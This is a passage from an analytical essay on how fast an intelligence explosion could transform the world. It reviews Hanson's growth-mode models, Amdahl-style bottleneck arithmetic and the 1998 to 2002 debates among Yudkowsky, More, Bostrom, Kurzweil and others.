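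However, the number of researchers is a questionable measure of effort, because laboratories also gave their researchers far more computing power for experiments over the same years. If some of the software gains came from those experiments, effort grew faster than headcount, and the true *r* is lower than the estimate. One of the main inputs has an interval of 5 to 14 months, so this correction could change whether *r* is above the threshold of 1.

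A companion paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, uses the model to estimate probabilities. It gives about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance for at least ten years of progress. The chances of the same gains within four months are about 40% and 10%. These takeoffs would be fast by any ordinary standard, but much slower than the "couple of weeks" that Yudkowsky gave Hixson. The estimates also cover only progress in AI, not in factories, medicine or anything else.

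None of this begins until AIs can do the research without people, a condition Yudkowsky also set for his series. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates a 60% or greater chance that this will happen by the end of 2028. He says he reached this view reluctantly, from public information.

Waiting remains a problem even if no new hardware has to be built. A million automated researchers would have to share the existing computers to test their ideas, and training a new model can take months. Forethought replies that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so the waits would shrink as software improved. That is plausible, but if a new method halves the computing power that a model needs, the laboratory has to choose between training an equally good model in half the time and training a better one in the same time.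 Ever-shorter doubling times require both a better researcher and a shorter wait.

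## The evidence of economic growth

Hanson treated the speed of an intelligence explosion as a question about world output. If superhuman machines transform the world within days, the world economy has to grow faster than it ever has, and economists know something about what makes growth rates change. On 17 September 1998 Hanson asked Yudkowsky which precedents he would accept as relevant, suggesting the growth of cities, the domestication of animals and scientific progress, among others. Hanson was sceptical about rapid growth when he began studying the precedents himself, but within two years his research led him to forecast that the world economy might come to double every two weeks.

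### One jump in output, or faster growth

In his sceptical 1998 comment on Vinge, he argues that faster or smarter thinking shortens certain calculations, which lowers the cost of certain kinds of production. This raises output once, but gives no reason to expect the economy to grow faster afterwards.

Suppose world output doubles every 15 years and a new machine makes the whole economy 50% more productive overnight. Output immediately reaches the level it would otherwise have reached in about nine years, then continues to double every 15 years. A tenfold jump equals fifty years of growth and a hundredfold jump equals a century, so the argument rules out sudden change only if something limits the size of the jump. It also covers only a single improvement. If computers improve every year, output jumps every year, and these repeated jumps add to the growth rate. Hanson later built a model on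 that idea.

Hanson's examples of steady or shrinking gains, from IQ scores to Moore's Law, fit this argument, but the learning curves of factory workers are poor evidence for it. Factory productivity follows a power law, so each doubling of experience brings the same percentage gain. A factory with constant output needs one month to double its first month's experience and 512 months for the tenth doubling, so its gains slow down. But if production grows exponentially, the doublings come at equal intervals and the gains stay steady.

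Hanson had also raised two historical objections on 7 September to the idea that progress keeps pace with the speed of the processors doing the thinking. Progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years, until about 1900, while human brains ran no faster. In the twentieth century computers became vastly faster, but progress hardly sped up. The first objection also supports his opponents, since it shows that growth rates can change enormously. Hanson granted that growth might speed up as the economy gets larger, and that smarter machines would in effect enlarge it. But that process had been going on for millennia, so he saw no reason to expect it to produce growth faster than the historical trend.

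### Finney's reply and the arithmetic of a century

In response to the second objection, Finney argued that computers would eventually supply most of the world's thinking. By Hanson's estimate, this meant that output might double every two years.

A century of growth at a 15-year doubling time is about 6.7 doublings, or a hundredfold increase. How long the same increase takes depends on the doubling time:

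| Output doubles every | A century's growth takes |
|---|---|
| 15 years | 100 years |
| 2 years | 13 years |
| 2 weeks | 13 weeks |
| 1 day | 1 week |

An economy that doubled every two years would radically change ordinary life, but fitting a century of growth into a week would require it to double every day, about 730 times as fast.

Finney also replied that economic growth might be the wrong measure. Laboratories could produce ideas far faster than society adopted them, and he imagined a "social shear" in which some people pushed ahead, others hung back and still others tried to hold society together. Hanson answered that there had always been many more ideas than anyone could put into practice, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long limited growth.

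That is historically accurate, but it implies that discovery and use can run at different speeds. A laboratory might get decades ahead without affecting world output. Growth figures are therefore good evidence of how fast the world changes, but not of how capable one machine could become.

### Why one invention rarely speeds up the economy

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, explained the slow absorption with supply and demand. Technology creates investment projects, and savers decide how much capital to put into them. Savers ask for a return of

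*r* = *p* + *ag*

where *p* is the rate at which people discount the future (about 3% a year), *a* is their aversion to risk (about 1) and *g* is the growth of consumption per person. People who expect to be much richer next year have less reason to save today, so they demand a higher return. At 2% growth they ask for 5%.

The market return depends on the worst project that investors still find worth funding. A brilliant invention that improves only a few projects does not change that one. Hanson thought the high returns of brilliant projects would not raise growth much either, because competition uses up most of those returns. Microsoft's control of PC operating systems gave it very profitable investments, but its rivals had earlier spent heavily competing for that position because they could see its value. Investors start each project as soon as it promises an ordinary return, long before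 it would be most profitable.

Bottlenecks add to the delay. Even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, consumers would save little at first, because most of what they pay is for delivery. Cheap computers were of limited use without people who understood both the machines and the business, and the cost of training those people had not fallen nearly as fast. Hanson concluded that no single technology was likely to push the economy into very fast growth quickly, a view close to More's about institutions. Ten years later he was still telling engineers, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, that a spectacular gain in one part of a tractor usually improves the whole tractor only slightly.

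Hanson did expect the accumulation of all technologies to speed up growth. Let *x* be the share of capital that goes into making more capital, divided by the share of the return that investors keep for themselves. With Hanson's figures for 1995, his equations give a total growth rate of 1.6% × *x*/(1 − *x*). That is 3.4% a year when *x* is 68%, 14% when it is 90% and 158% when it is 99%. Hanson estimated that *x* had risen from 13% in 1750 to 34% in 1825, 50% in 1905 and 68% in 1995. Extending this trend, he expected *x* to approach 100%, and growth to rise sharply, around 2150.

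The forecast rests on little evidence. Hanson had data for four dates, and the data for the earliest came from two countries. He calculated *x* from the growth rates, so its upward trend is the past acceleration of growth expressed differently.

### A doubling time of two weeks

In the same month as that paper, Hanson made a much more dramatic claim on the Extropians list. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) wrote that the world economy might move within about fifty years to a faster mode of growth, with a doubling time between one month and four years. Instead of asking what a particular technology could do, as he had before, he looked at how growth had changed in the past.

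The full argument is in Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, which he revised heavily in 2000. He started from world output estimates by the economic historian Brad De Long and replaced the oldest figures, which gave him 54 data points going back two million years. He then fitted them with a few periods of steady exponential growth. The version he preferred, from May 2000, has three economic modes, and he put the growth of the largest animal brains before them for comparison:

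| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Faster than the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 145 times |

The surprising date for industry comes from the way Hanson joined the modes. If *x* is the output of the old mode and *y* that of the new one, total output is (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*), which is simple addition when *a* = 1. A larger *a* makes the switch between modes sharper, and an *a* near zero makes it very slow. The fit gave 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which developed alongside farming and helped it. On this reading, the industrial revolution was only half complete in 2000, so output was doubling every 15 years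 rather than every six.

If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the three factors in the table, output will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". He announced the paper to the list in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?* (Hanson 2000), where he admitted that he was basically predicting a "singularity" in the next century. Three weeks later he described the forecast as "a fantastic and radical prediction, to be sure".

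Hanson revised his estimate over time. In a later abstract he was more cautious about the evidence but suggested faster growth, writing that the record "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. He gave seven to sixteen days in a 2004 essay, and a week to a month in a 2008 passage reprinted by Econlib (2008).

### How far apart the two sides were

In June 1999 Yudkowsky described himself and Hanson as opposite ends of a spectrum on the Extropians list, but thought an average person would see them as arguing over the dotting of an i. He had a point about top speed. If output doubles every two weeks, a century's growth takes three months. Someone who expects that growth in a week differs from Hanson by a factor of about fourteen, while Hanson differs by a factor of nearly four hundred from anyone who expects output to keep doubling every 15 years.

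Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed more about what would grow and how much warning people would get. Yudkowsky expected one mind to outpace everyone else. Hanson described the whole economy, with its firms, wages and investors, and expected the acceleration to take years. His 2004 essay gives an example in which the transition is as gradual as the industrial one. World growth is 6% in 2040, barely changes in 2041, and then rises to 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. Output grows about 28-fold from 2042 through 2046, an increase that would take 72 years at a 15-year doubling time.

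Whether Hanson's scenario counts as gradual depends on the definition. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, examined one that calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In Hanson's scenario, output first doubles within a calendar year in 2045, and over the four years before that it grows by a factor of 1.97. The scenario therefore narrowly fails the test for a slow takeoff, even though Hanson was the list's leading sceptic about speed.

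### Replacing labour

Finney noticed that Hanson's papers seemed to contradict each other. When he forwarded the 2004 essay to the list, he asked how Hanson could think the economy absorbs even very broad technologies slowly and also expect uploads, or some other computer technology, to push it into a new growth mode (Finney 2004).

Hanson argued that space colonies and new energy sources would not produce fast growth, because people spend only a small part of their income on land and energy. By contrast, about 70% of world income pays for human labour. Machines had so far made workers more productive and so more valuable, and the slow growth of the human population had limited economic growth. If machines could do nearly everything people do, firms could add workers as fast as they could build them. Such machines are the one kind of technology broad enough to meet the condition Hanson had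 set in 1998, that it must improve almost every form of investment.

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which he drafted in September 1998, worked out the size of the effect. In the simplest version of the model, output grows at the rate

(*A* + *αh* + *γc*) / (1 − *β* − *γ*)

*A* is the improvement in general technology (1% a year), *h* the growth of the human population (1.5%) and *c* the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35% a year). All these rates compound continuously, so a price that falls at 35% a year halves every two years. The Greek letters measure how much output depends on each input: 0.25 for labour (*α*), 0.5 for ordinary capital (*β*) and 0.02 for computers (*γ*). The denominator accounts for people turning some of any extra output into new capital, which produces still more.

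These numbers give growth of 4.3% a year and a doubling time of 16 years. If machines replace human labour, *α* falls from 0.25 to 0 and *γ*, the figure for computers, rises by the same amount to 0.27. The numerator grows fivefold, because a quarter of the economy now runs on something that halves in price every two years. The denominator falls by half, because the economy can now manufacture workers. Growth rises to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months.

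Hanson tried several variations. If customers insist that humans do a fifth of the work labour used to do, the doubling time is 27 months. If output depends 20% more on each of the inputs, the doubling time falls below six months. In a version where humans keep the jobs they are best at and computers take over the rest one by one, machines could go from doing a quarter of all job types to doing three quarters in four years, under favourable assumptions. Wages eventually fall about as fast as the price of computers, although people who own capital can still get rich.

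The 18-month figure is close to the two years Hanson had offered Finney, and it comes from a mechanism, while the two-week figure comes from a pattern in past growth. Hanson's account of how growth modes begin also favours the slower figure. He supposed that a new mode starts as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy, and pointed out that scientific journals had been doubling every 15 years since about 1750, when world output took roughly a century to double. The obvious candidate in 2000 was computer hardware, which doubled every one to two years, and nothing of any size was doubling every two weeks.

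But the model does not fully answer Finney's question, because it leaves out the delays he had asked about. Hanson assumed that the economy can produce and use any form of capital instantly, and that nothing wears out. These simplifications are normal when growth is 4% a year, but they matter a good deal at 45%. At a two-week doubling time they determine the result, because a chip factory takes longer than two weeks to build.

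### How technologies spread

Sandberg addressed the missing delay in his contribution to the 1998 discussion. Adoption of a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. A few enthusiasts and rich people buy it first, then adoption climbs steeply and levels off when nearly everyone has it. In the 1980s Swedes called the mobile phone a *yuppie-nalle*, or yuppie's teddy bear, but by 1998 so many people had one that owning it conferred no status. Sandberg also thought each new technology was spreading faster than the last.

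He was concerned about inequality. People who get one powerful technology early are better placed to get the next, so exponential growth makes the gaps between groups grow exponentially unless trade, publication and imitation close them. Suppose some countries adopt every new technology ten years after the leaders. If the leaders' output doubles every 15 years, the late adopters produce about 63% as much. If it doubles every two years, they produce 3% as much. If it doubles every two weeks, they are 260 doublings behind, and it no longer makes sense to speak of a single world economy. For world output to double in weeks, new methods have to spread in weeks too.

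The alternative is that a small group breaks away, which is roughly what Yudkowsky expected. Sandberg doubted this was possible, because people specialise as knowledge grows and any large project needs experts from many fields. He guessed that a community would need to be somewhere between the size of a small nation and the entire world economy to keep developing technology indefinitely. A superintelligence that had mastered every field might escape that limit, but Sandberg said he had made few assumptions about amplified intelligence, so his estimate applies to people.

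### Later models of AI and growth

Later economists mostly follow Hanson's mechanism and add research to it. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defines explosive growth as more than 30% a year, enough to double world output every two to three years. Davidson explains past growth as a loop: more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output. The loop broke when richer parents began to have fewer children. In the leading economies, output per person has since grown at a constant rate for about 150 years. If AI could do human work, extra output would again buy extra workers, restoring the loop.

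The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that a small change in one exponent can overturn such results. Once machines replace labour completely, output depends only on the stock of things that people can accumulate, *K*, and might be modelled as *K*^*α*. The exponent *α* works like *p* for a self-improving machine, so output explodes if *α* is above 1, and growth eventually slows if it is even slightly below.

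The objection is correct about the long run, but the slowdown can take decades. Take an economy that starts at 30% growth with *α* = 0.9. After its capital has grown a thousandfold, capital is still growing at 15% a year, and the whole expansion takes 33 years, against 23 years at a constant 30%. Hanson's 18-month result does not depend on the knife edge, since he assumed diminishing returns throughout, but one of his variations does. When he let technology improve with experience, moving less than 4% of labour's role to machines cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and moving 4% left the model with no steady growth rate. An economy that close to the edge would probably have crossed it long ago, so this variation deserves little weight.

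The last few jobs that machines cannot do may matter more than the exact value of *α*. Economists describe the problem with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Trammell and Korinek explained the concept for readers from outside economics in an earlier version of *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* (2023, revised September 2025). Suppose production needs every task in fixed proportions, machines do 90% of the tasks at no cost, and all the people move to the remaining 10%. Output rises tenfold and then stops, because there are no more people to move. This is Hanson's one-time jump again, equal to fifty years of growth. In his machine-intelligence model, by contrast, a surplus of machines can partly make up for a shortage of people, so the economy still doubles every 27 months with a fifth of labour's role reserved for humans. The two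 results differ only in the assumed elasticity, which nobody can measure for jobs that machines have not yet taken over.

### What three transitions can show

Hanson's two-week forecast depends on three past accelerations, one of which compares the size of brains with the size of an economy. Three cases are weak evidence about a fourth, even if all three are sound and a fourth is coming that resembles them. When four numbers come from the same distribution in no particular order, the chance that the fourth falls between the lowest and highest of the first three is one half. The range from 1.3 to 2.3 weeks therefore deserves at most even odds, and lower odds if the data are in doubt. If the brain comparison is excluded, only two cases remain and the chance falls to one third.

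The data are quite uncertain. DeLong (1998) multiplied output per person by an extra factor of four since 1800, "somewhat arbitrarily", to allow for goods that had not existed before. Finney found that alarming when he read Hanson's paper in March 2000. He also questioned whether industry could double every 6.3 years, when the stock market had taken more like 15 to 20 for most of the century. The version Finney read included a further growth mode in prehistory, and the earliest acceleration in that version was only about tenfold. By Hanson's method, a tenfold acceleration of industry would mean a doubling time of seven months. By May, Hanson had replaced the oldest population figures, which were forty-year-old guesses from a single source, with estimates based on genetics, and the tenfold case had disappeared. He had good reason to replace them, but the regularity behind the forecast appeared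 only with the new figures. Hanson later called the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor" in *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

Hanson's second model, a simple sum of four exponentials, fits almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, and allows a next doubling time of anything from two and a half weeks to four years. Others doubt that there were separate modes. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* treats it as undisputed that growth has been far faster since the industrial revolution than before, but leaves open whether a new mode began or growth had been accelerating continuously. Roodman's (2020) statistical model of continuous growth fits most of the record since 10,000 BC, but growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the model predicts, and growth in recent decades has been surprisingly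 steady.

That steadiness is a problem for Hanson too. In his preferred model, output is doubling about every twelve and a half years at the crossover in 2020, and growth is speeding up. Davidson puts the doubling time in 2021 at 20 to 30 years. Part of the difference comes from De Long's factor of four, which adds about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth if spread evenly over two centuries. That correction shortens a 25-year doubling time to 20 years, which is still much longer than the model implies.

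Hanson tested his models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the crossover around 2060. However, the industrial revolution was well under way by 1900, so the test shows that the models can extrapolate an acceleration that has already begun.

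A harder test is to apply Hanson's method before the last transition. Someone in 1700 with his table, minus its last row, would have divided farming's doubling time of 909 years by 150 and 250 and forecast a new mode in which output doubled every four to six years. Output in the twentieth century actually doubled every 15 years, so this forecast, though it would have seemed insane, would have been much closer to the truth than a forecast of no change. To estimate the date, the same person would have assumed that farming would last as many doublings as hunting had, nearly nine, and would have expected the industrial revolution in about 3200.

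## Whether milder technologies could be enough

In Hanson's growth model, growth was rapid only when machines could do nearly everything people do. Members of the lists expected weaker technologies to arrive first: better networks, smarter and faster humans, and molecular manufacturing. If one of these could produce a century of progress in a few days, it would hardly matter whether an AI could redesign itself. Most of the debaters doubted that any of them could do this alone, and simple arithmetic shows why.

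### What a century in a week requires

Researchers would have to work about 36,500 times as fast as they do now to do a century's technical work in a day, or about 5,200 times as fast to do it in a week.

Other forecasts of the period were milder than they sounded. Kurzweil expected the twenty-first century to bring 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, an average speed-up of 200 times. In September 2000, a member of the Extropians list calculated that steady growth of about 7% a year would achieve this. Vinge's 1993 essay moved developments from "a million years" away into the next century, which implied an average speed-up of 10,000 times. Broderick wrote in *Excerpts from The Spike* that imagination fails when change runs at a thousand times the customary rate, "let alone a million times". A century of change would take five weeks at the first rate and 53 minutes at the second.

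All these figures refer to the whole of the work, including the parts that involve no thinking. Suppose that a share *s* of the work goes no faster than before and the rest goes *k* times as fast. The total speed-up is

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

However large *k* becomes, the total speedup stays below 1/*s*. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. A century in a week requires *s* below about 0.02%, and a century in a day requires *s* below 0.003%.

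| Share of the work that stays slow | Century's work if the rest goes 1,000 times as fast | Century's work if the rest goes a million times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 10 years |
| 1% | 13 months | 1 year |
| 0.1% | 73 days | 37 days |
| 0.01% | 40 days | 4 days |
| none | 37 days | 53 minutes |

With 1% of the work still slow, making the thinkers a thousand times faster again saves only about a month.

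The limit of 0.02% is one week in a century. A single month-long experiment rules out a century of progress in a week if everything else has to wait for its result. But independent experiments can run at the same time, so *s* covers only the longest chain of steps in which each has to wait for the one before. Nobody in the debate tried to measure that chain. Faster minds raise *k* without changing *s*, but *s* can also fall, because better laboratories and factories shorten the slow steps and a wiser mind might need fewer of them.

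### Firms and networks

Sullivan thought that the modern economy was already a superhuman intelligence. In a post of 13 September 1998 he wrote that no one person can fully understand a Boeing 747, or even Microsoft Excel. Literacy, reliable contracts and prices allow people to form companies that make such things, and then to break up and recombine as they do in Silicon Valley. The same pool of people had formed a war machine in the 1940s and a Moon programme in the 1960s, and dissolved both afterwards. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind, but makes decisions based on more information processing than any human could do.

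Sullivan thought that direct links between brains would change what it means to be human, but that organisations would work much as before, with lower training costs and perhaps more honest staff. An economist might see only a modest rise in national income.

His example is good evidence that superhuman ability does not by itself bring explosive progress. Companies have for centuries done things no individual could, and world output still takes 15 years or more to double. But companies are made up of people who think and talk at the usual speed, so their history is a poor guide to what a superhuman mind could do if it also thought a thousand times faster.

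Hanson used a related example when he and Yudkowsky resumed their dispute in 2008. Some companies specialise in tools for making other tools. If tool A helps to improve B, B helps C, C helps D and D helps A, all four improve together. Occasionally, conditions especially favour this mutual improvement in a group of tools. Self-improvement in Hanson's sense is an ordinary feature of economies, and it usually involves many firms.

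Daniel Clemmensen, who had predicted in May 1996 that the Singularity would occur within a decade, expected far more from networks. According to Broderick, he regarded the printing press and the computer as thresholds that had each sped up progress, and he thought the next threshold would let others follow very quickly. Humans and machines joined through the Internet would reach a critical mass, perhaps around 2006, and together they would rewrite and enlarge themselves within weeks. Clemmensen offered the thresholds as an analogy and said he had no mathematical model.

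In October 1997 Yudkowsky told him that the last step, from a superhuman network to the Singularity, might take "considerably less than two weeks" if anyone had connected a protein synthesis machine to the Web. The network could use the machine to make molecules to order. In both versions, therefore, the speed comes from self-rewriting software and molecular manufacturing, the strongest technologies under discussion, and the network only supplies the first mind. Nothing of the kind happened in 2006.

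### Smarter people

Max More thought superintelligence would most likely come from integrating humans and machines more closely. Many people would then acquire it at about the same time, so its effects would spread sooner than those of a single brilliant computer. He still didn't think this would amount to a Singularity.

Yudkowsky agreed with him that this route was slow. In a reply to Finney on 12 September 1998, Yudkowsky called intelligence enhancement "a Slow Horizon" because its loop has two stages. Smarter people have to develop better technology, and then the technology has to make people smarter. The loop has only one stage for an AI that rewrites its own program. Yudkowsky had written guides to enhancing intelligence by neurosurgery, and reported that the methods needed years of preparation and would have to begin in infancy to be really effective. If each round takes the 25 years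 an enhanced baby needs to become a working scientist, four rounds take a century.

Yudkowsky (1998) did not doubt that such methods would work. In *Singularity Analysis*, a long reply to the other commentators on Vinge, he suggested that adding neurons to one of the brain's abilities would make that ability faster and its perceptions finer. He admitted that this was hard to prove without further experiments.

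Yudkowsky's ranking of these technologies by power differed from his ranking by speed. In November 1996, writing to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine, he described intelligence enhancement as "far more powerful" than the material abundance his correspondent had in mind (Yudkowsky, 1996, *Nanotechnology*). But in an outline of his that the list discussed that month, nanotechnology replaces the economy first, and intelligence amplification, with its "runaway positive feedback", comes later. By 1998 he expected AI to arrive before either.

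Vinge was less sure that amplification would stay slow. He warned that it could "sneak up on us" from research that the public would not think relevant. That would give people less warning, but even an unexpected drug or implant would have to reach many people, who would then have to do research with their enhanced minds.

### Faster people

Vinge's fast-thinking dog became the standard example of the limits of speed. In his own comment on Vinge, More wrote that a very fast dog still cannot play chess, solve differential equations, direct a film or read one of Vinge's novels.

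Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen commentators, was working on a model of an economy in which software agents trade knowledge. He applied the same reasoning to Moore's Law. If programmers can model the intelligence of a small insect today and have a million times the memory and speed in forty years, he wrote, all they will get is "a lot of very fast insects". He argued that better minds require better designs, which have to come from slow humans or automatic evolution. He had high hopes for evolved programs but expected evolution to be slow where each trial takes a long time, as with spacecraft controls, and where a failed trial could kill people, as in a nuclear power station or a heart transplant.

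The dog and the insects show that hardware alone does not make a mind wiser. They are a weaker argument against uploads, because uploads start with human abilities. Human minds can achieve a century of ordinary technological progress. People invented the transistor at normal speed, which no dog would have done in a thousand years. A large enough community of uploads running 5,200 times faster could do a century's thinking in a week without being any wiser than we are. It would need strong superhumanity only for inventions that people could never make.

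On 8 September 1998 Bostrom pointed out that uploads avoid the problem of writing software that is cleverer than a human. He assumed that engineers would have a general assembler, a machine able to build almost any arrangement of atoms, in the first half of the twenty-first century. With it they could scan and copy human brains and build computers fast enough to run the copies at high speed. Drexler had sketched a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a human brain. Bostrom thought that weak superintelligence would be "sufficient" for a singularity given such hardware. Vinge accepted that uploading, in particular, got round most people's reasons for thinking superhuman intelligence impossible.

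The argument depends on nanotechnology for copying the brains and for the computers. It may also need nanotechnology for research and manufacturing, because uploads that had to use ordinary laboratories and factories would spend nearly all their time waiting. More put this problem first in his list of their handicaps. He argued that a superfast human intelligence would still have to run experiments, wait for results and obtain the cooperation of slower minds. It would also have the same limited imagination and the same trouble with long chains of reasoning as before.

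Max More thought that a few such minds would make little difference, and that millions of them working together would bring "impressively swift improvements" but no radical break. Of the limits on progress he proposed, the number of minds is the weakest, because anyone who can run one upload can copy it as fast as computers become available. He also argued that people can already match one fast thinker by dividing a task among many ordinary ones, but this works only for steps that can be done in parallel.

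### Nanotechnology or superintelligence alone

Bostrom expected no singularity from nanotechnology alone, because people would still have to do the design work. The bottleneck formula leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that design takes up only 5% of the time that technical progress now requires, and that assemblers reduce the other 95% to nothing. Human design would then be the bottleneck, and progress would be twenty times faster, so a century's worth would take five years. That would be an enormous upheaval, but it would still be about 260 times too slow to fit a century's progress into a week.

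Superintelligence without nanotechnology would make thinking almost instantaneous but would not speed up building. If thinking now accounts for 95% of the work, a century's work would again take five years. Bostrom still allowed that a singularity might occur in this case, "especially if we think that subjective experiences and intelligent processing" are themselves among the important features of the world. By that standard, the world would change enormously if most of the thinking and feeling on Earth moved into computers in a week, even if roads and houses stayed the same. Bostrom and More disagreed partly because More was looking for changes in the physical and economic world.

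Bostrom thought that neither superintelligence nor nanotechnology would exist for long without the other. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Nanotechnology would easily provide more computing power than a human brain has, and programmers could use that power to try neural networks or genetic algorithms. His intuition was that they would succeed fairly soon, "perhaps as little as a few years" later. If they failed, the first superintelligences might be uploads. If uploading failed too, superintelligence would have to wait until somebody made one of the two approaches work.

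Others were less confident about nanotechnology. One list member, replying to Yudkowsky's outline in 1996, asked how much progress there had been since researchers spelled out "IBM" with single atoms, and thought an accurate timeline was impossible. Sandberg expected the technology to develop fast, as computers had, but warned that people who can make powerful nanodevices may still have trouble making them do anything useful. These doubts concern how long people would take to build the first good assembler and learn to use it. A superintelligence might do both faster, but it would have to start with whatever equipment people had already built.

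### A surge instead of a singularity

More's essay, "Singularity Meets Economy", makes the fullest case from 1998 that the world would change slowly even if a superintelligence appeared suddenly. He granted, for the sake of argument, a leap "well beyond human intelligence" within a few decades. He argued that the superintelligence would still need plenty of money and would have to work with people, companies and other machines, most of them slower than it was. Physical changes would take time unless advanced nanotechnology and robotics already existed. As the superintelligence became part of the economy, it would speed up everything around it slightly, but it would mostly have to move at the pace of the large organisations it depended on.

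He gave office computers as an example. Companies had used them for decades, but productivity gains began to show only in the late 1990s, after managers had reorganised work around the machines. He expected that even a greatly advanced superintelligence would make no dramatic difference in a world where billions of augmented humans worked through networked corporations. The speed of change would depend on how many superintelligences there were and how far they outperformed people. "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity," he concluded, though he acknowledged that he might be wrong.

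Another of the thirteen commentators similarly argued that a "simple resistive term" (in effect, friction) in the equations makes any singularity finite, and that a small group that took off on its own would still depend on the rest of humanity for necessities.

Some of the obstacles More describes are stronger than others. Lack of money looks like a temporary one, because a superintelligence could earn it. The office computer is a good example of how slowly people change their habits, but a company staffed entirely by AIs would have few old habits to change, though its customers, suppliers and regulators would still have theirs. The need for experiments is a stronger objection, because it would slow progress even if everyone cooperated.

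Vinge's comparison with evolution suggests an answer, which is that a mind can simulate many experiments instead of running them. Finney added on 7 September that computers could run larger, more detailed and more realistic simulations than a human mind can, and mentioned the chess machine Deep Blue, which examined billions of positions without error. If a superintelligence could calculate the results of most experiments, the time needed for physical experiments would shrink along with the time needed for thinking.

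How far calculation could replace experiments depends on the field. Chess has a few exact rules, so a program can work out the consequences of a move without a real board. Engineers know the relevant laws well enough to test much of a chip or an aircraft by computer. In medicine, many of the rules are still unknown, and people find them by experiment. Michael Nielsen, a quantum theorist who also commented on Vinge, pointed out that computer scientists have proved that no conventional computer can efficiently solve a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, whatever program it runs. His example shows that intelligence cannot make every calculation fast, but it does not show that the calculations needed to replace experiments are among the hard ones.

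Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence would not stay dependent on the existing economy. In *Singularity Analysis* he expected AI to reach a level "sufficient for rapid infrastructure", by which he meant nanotechnology and perhaps quantum computers. The AI could then make its own tools at its own pace. In later posts he allowed three or four days for the first step, using an ordinary courier service. In May 2001 he also made fun of the idea that money would matter. He did not expect a superintelligence with nanotechnology to notice "the pieces of green paper" that others thought people would need to take part.

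This reply accepts More's exception. Both men thought that a superintelligence with mature nanotechnology could change the physical world quickly, and that one without it would have to wait. They disagreed about how long it would take to develop that nanotechnology. On this question Yudkowsky relied on Drexler, telling the list on 18 September that he had only an amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and that Drexler had assured him fast infrastructure was possible. But knowing that a fast assembler is possible does not tell us how many experiments it would take to build the first one, starting from existing laboratories. If those experiments include six months of work that nobody can speed up, the transformation takes at least six months.

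### More's dialogue with Kurzweil

Four years later, in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More and Kurzweil (2002) returned to the question of what could slow a Singularity. By then More was willing to call his own forecast a Singularity. He distinguished three kinds: a point beyond which prediction fails, AI running away from humanity, and "Singularity as Surge", a historically brief change from human to posthuman life in which the rate of change never becomes infinite. He expected the surge, and thought that people would probably gain very long lives before they gained superintelligence. He considered a runaway single AI "entirely possible" but less likely than a gradual merging of people and machines.

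He added that steel mills, electricity and the telephone had all taken decades to go from introduction to widespread effects. Fuel cells were decades old and only now about to contribute much energy. As a consultant, More had watched companies buy software for managing customer relations and fail with it, usually because they had planned badly or had not changed the way they worked and rewarded staff. Programming tools were also improving slowly. He expected different parts of technology and society to advance at different rates, "with the slower holding back the faster".

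Kurzweil agreed that the rates would differ but denied that the slow parts would hold back the fast ones. Some people still ploughed with oxen, he said, and this had not noticeably slowed Intel. He compared religious and cultural resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows round. For example, when politicians restricted research on embryonic stem cells, biologists put more effort into turning one type of adult cell directly into another, which Kurzweil thought would be the better method anyway. Like Sandberg, he thought that adoption was speeding up.

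Both are right about their own examples. A slow activity delays a fast one only if the fast one needs its products. Intel does not need oxen, but it needs factories, chemicals and machines for printing circuits, and a shortage of any of them would delay its next chip. Kurzweil's stream analogy also suits decades better than days, because a two-year detour barely affects a forecast for 2045, but a two-week detour would upset a forecast of a century of progress within a week.

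Kurzweil's own figures on software support More. He estimated that the price-performance of processors doubled every year or so, but the productivity of programmers only about every six years. After twelve years, the same money would buy about 4,000 times as much computing, but programmers would be only four times as productive. A project that once divided its time equally between computing and programming would then run about eight times as fast. Kurzweil regarded the slower rate as good news because it was still exponential. That holds for someone planning over forty years, but programming would soon take up almost all of the project's time.

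More and Kurzweil gave similar dates for the Singularity, and their views would have looked much alike to someone who expected a takeoff in days. More placed the posthuman Singularity between 2020 and 2100, most likely around the middle of the century, and thought the obstacles he described might delay it by a couple of years or perhaps twenty. Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029, by conversing so well that judges would take it for a human. He put the Singularity at about 2045 because he thought biotechnology, nanotechnology and other technologies would need the intervening years to mature.

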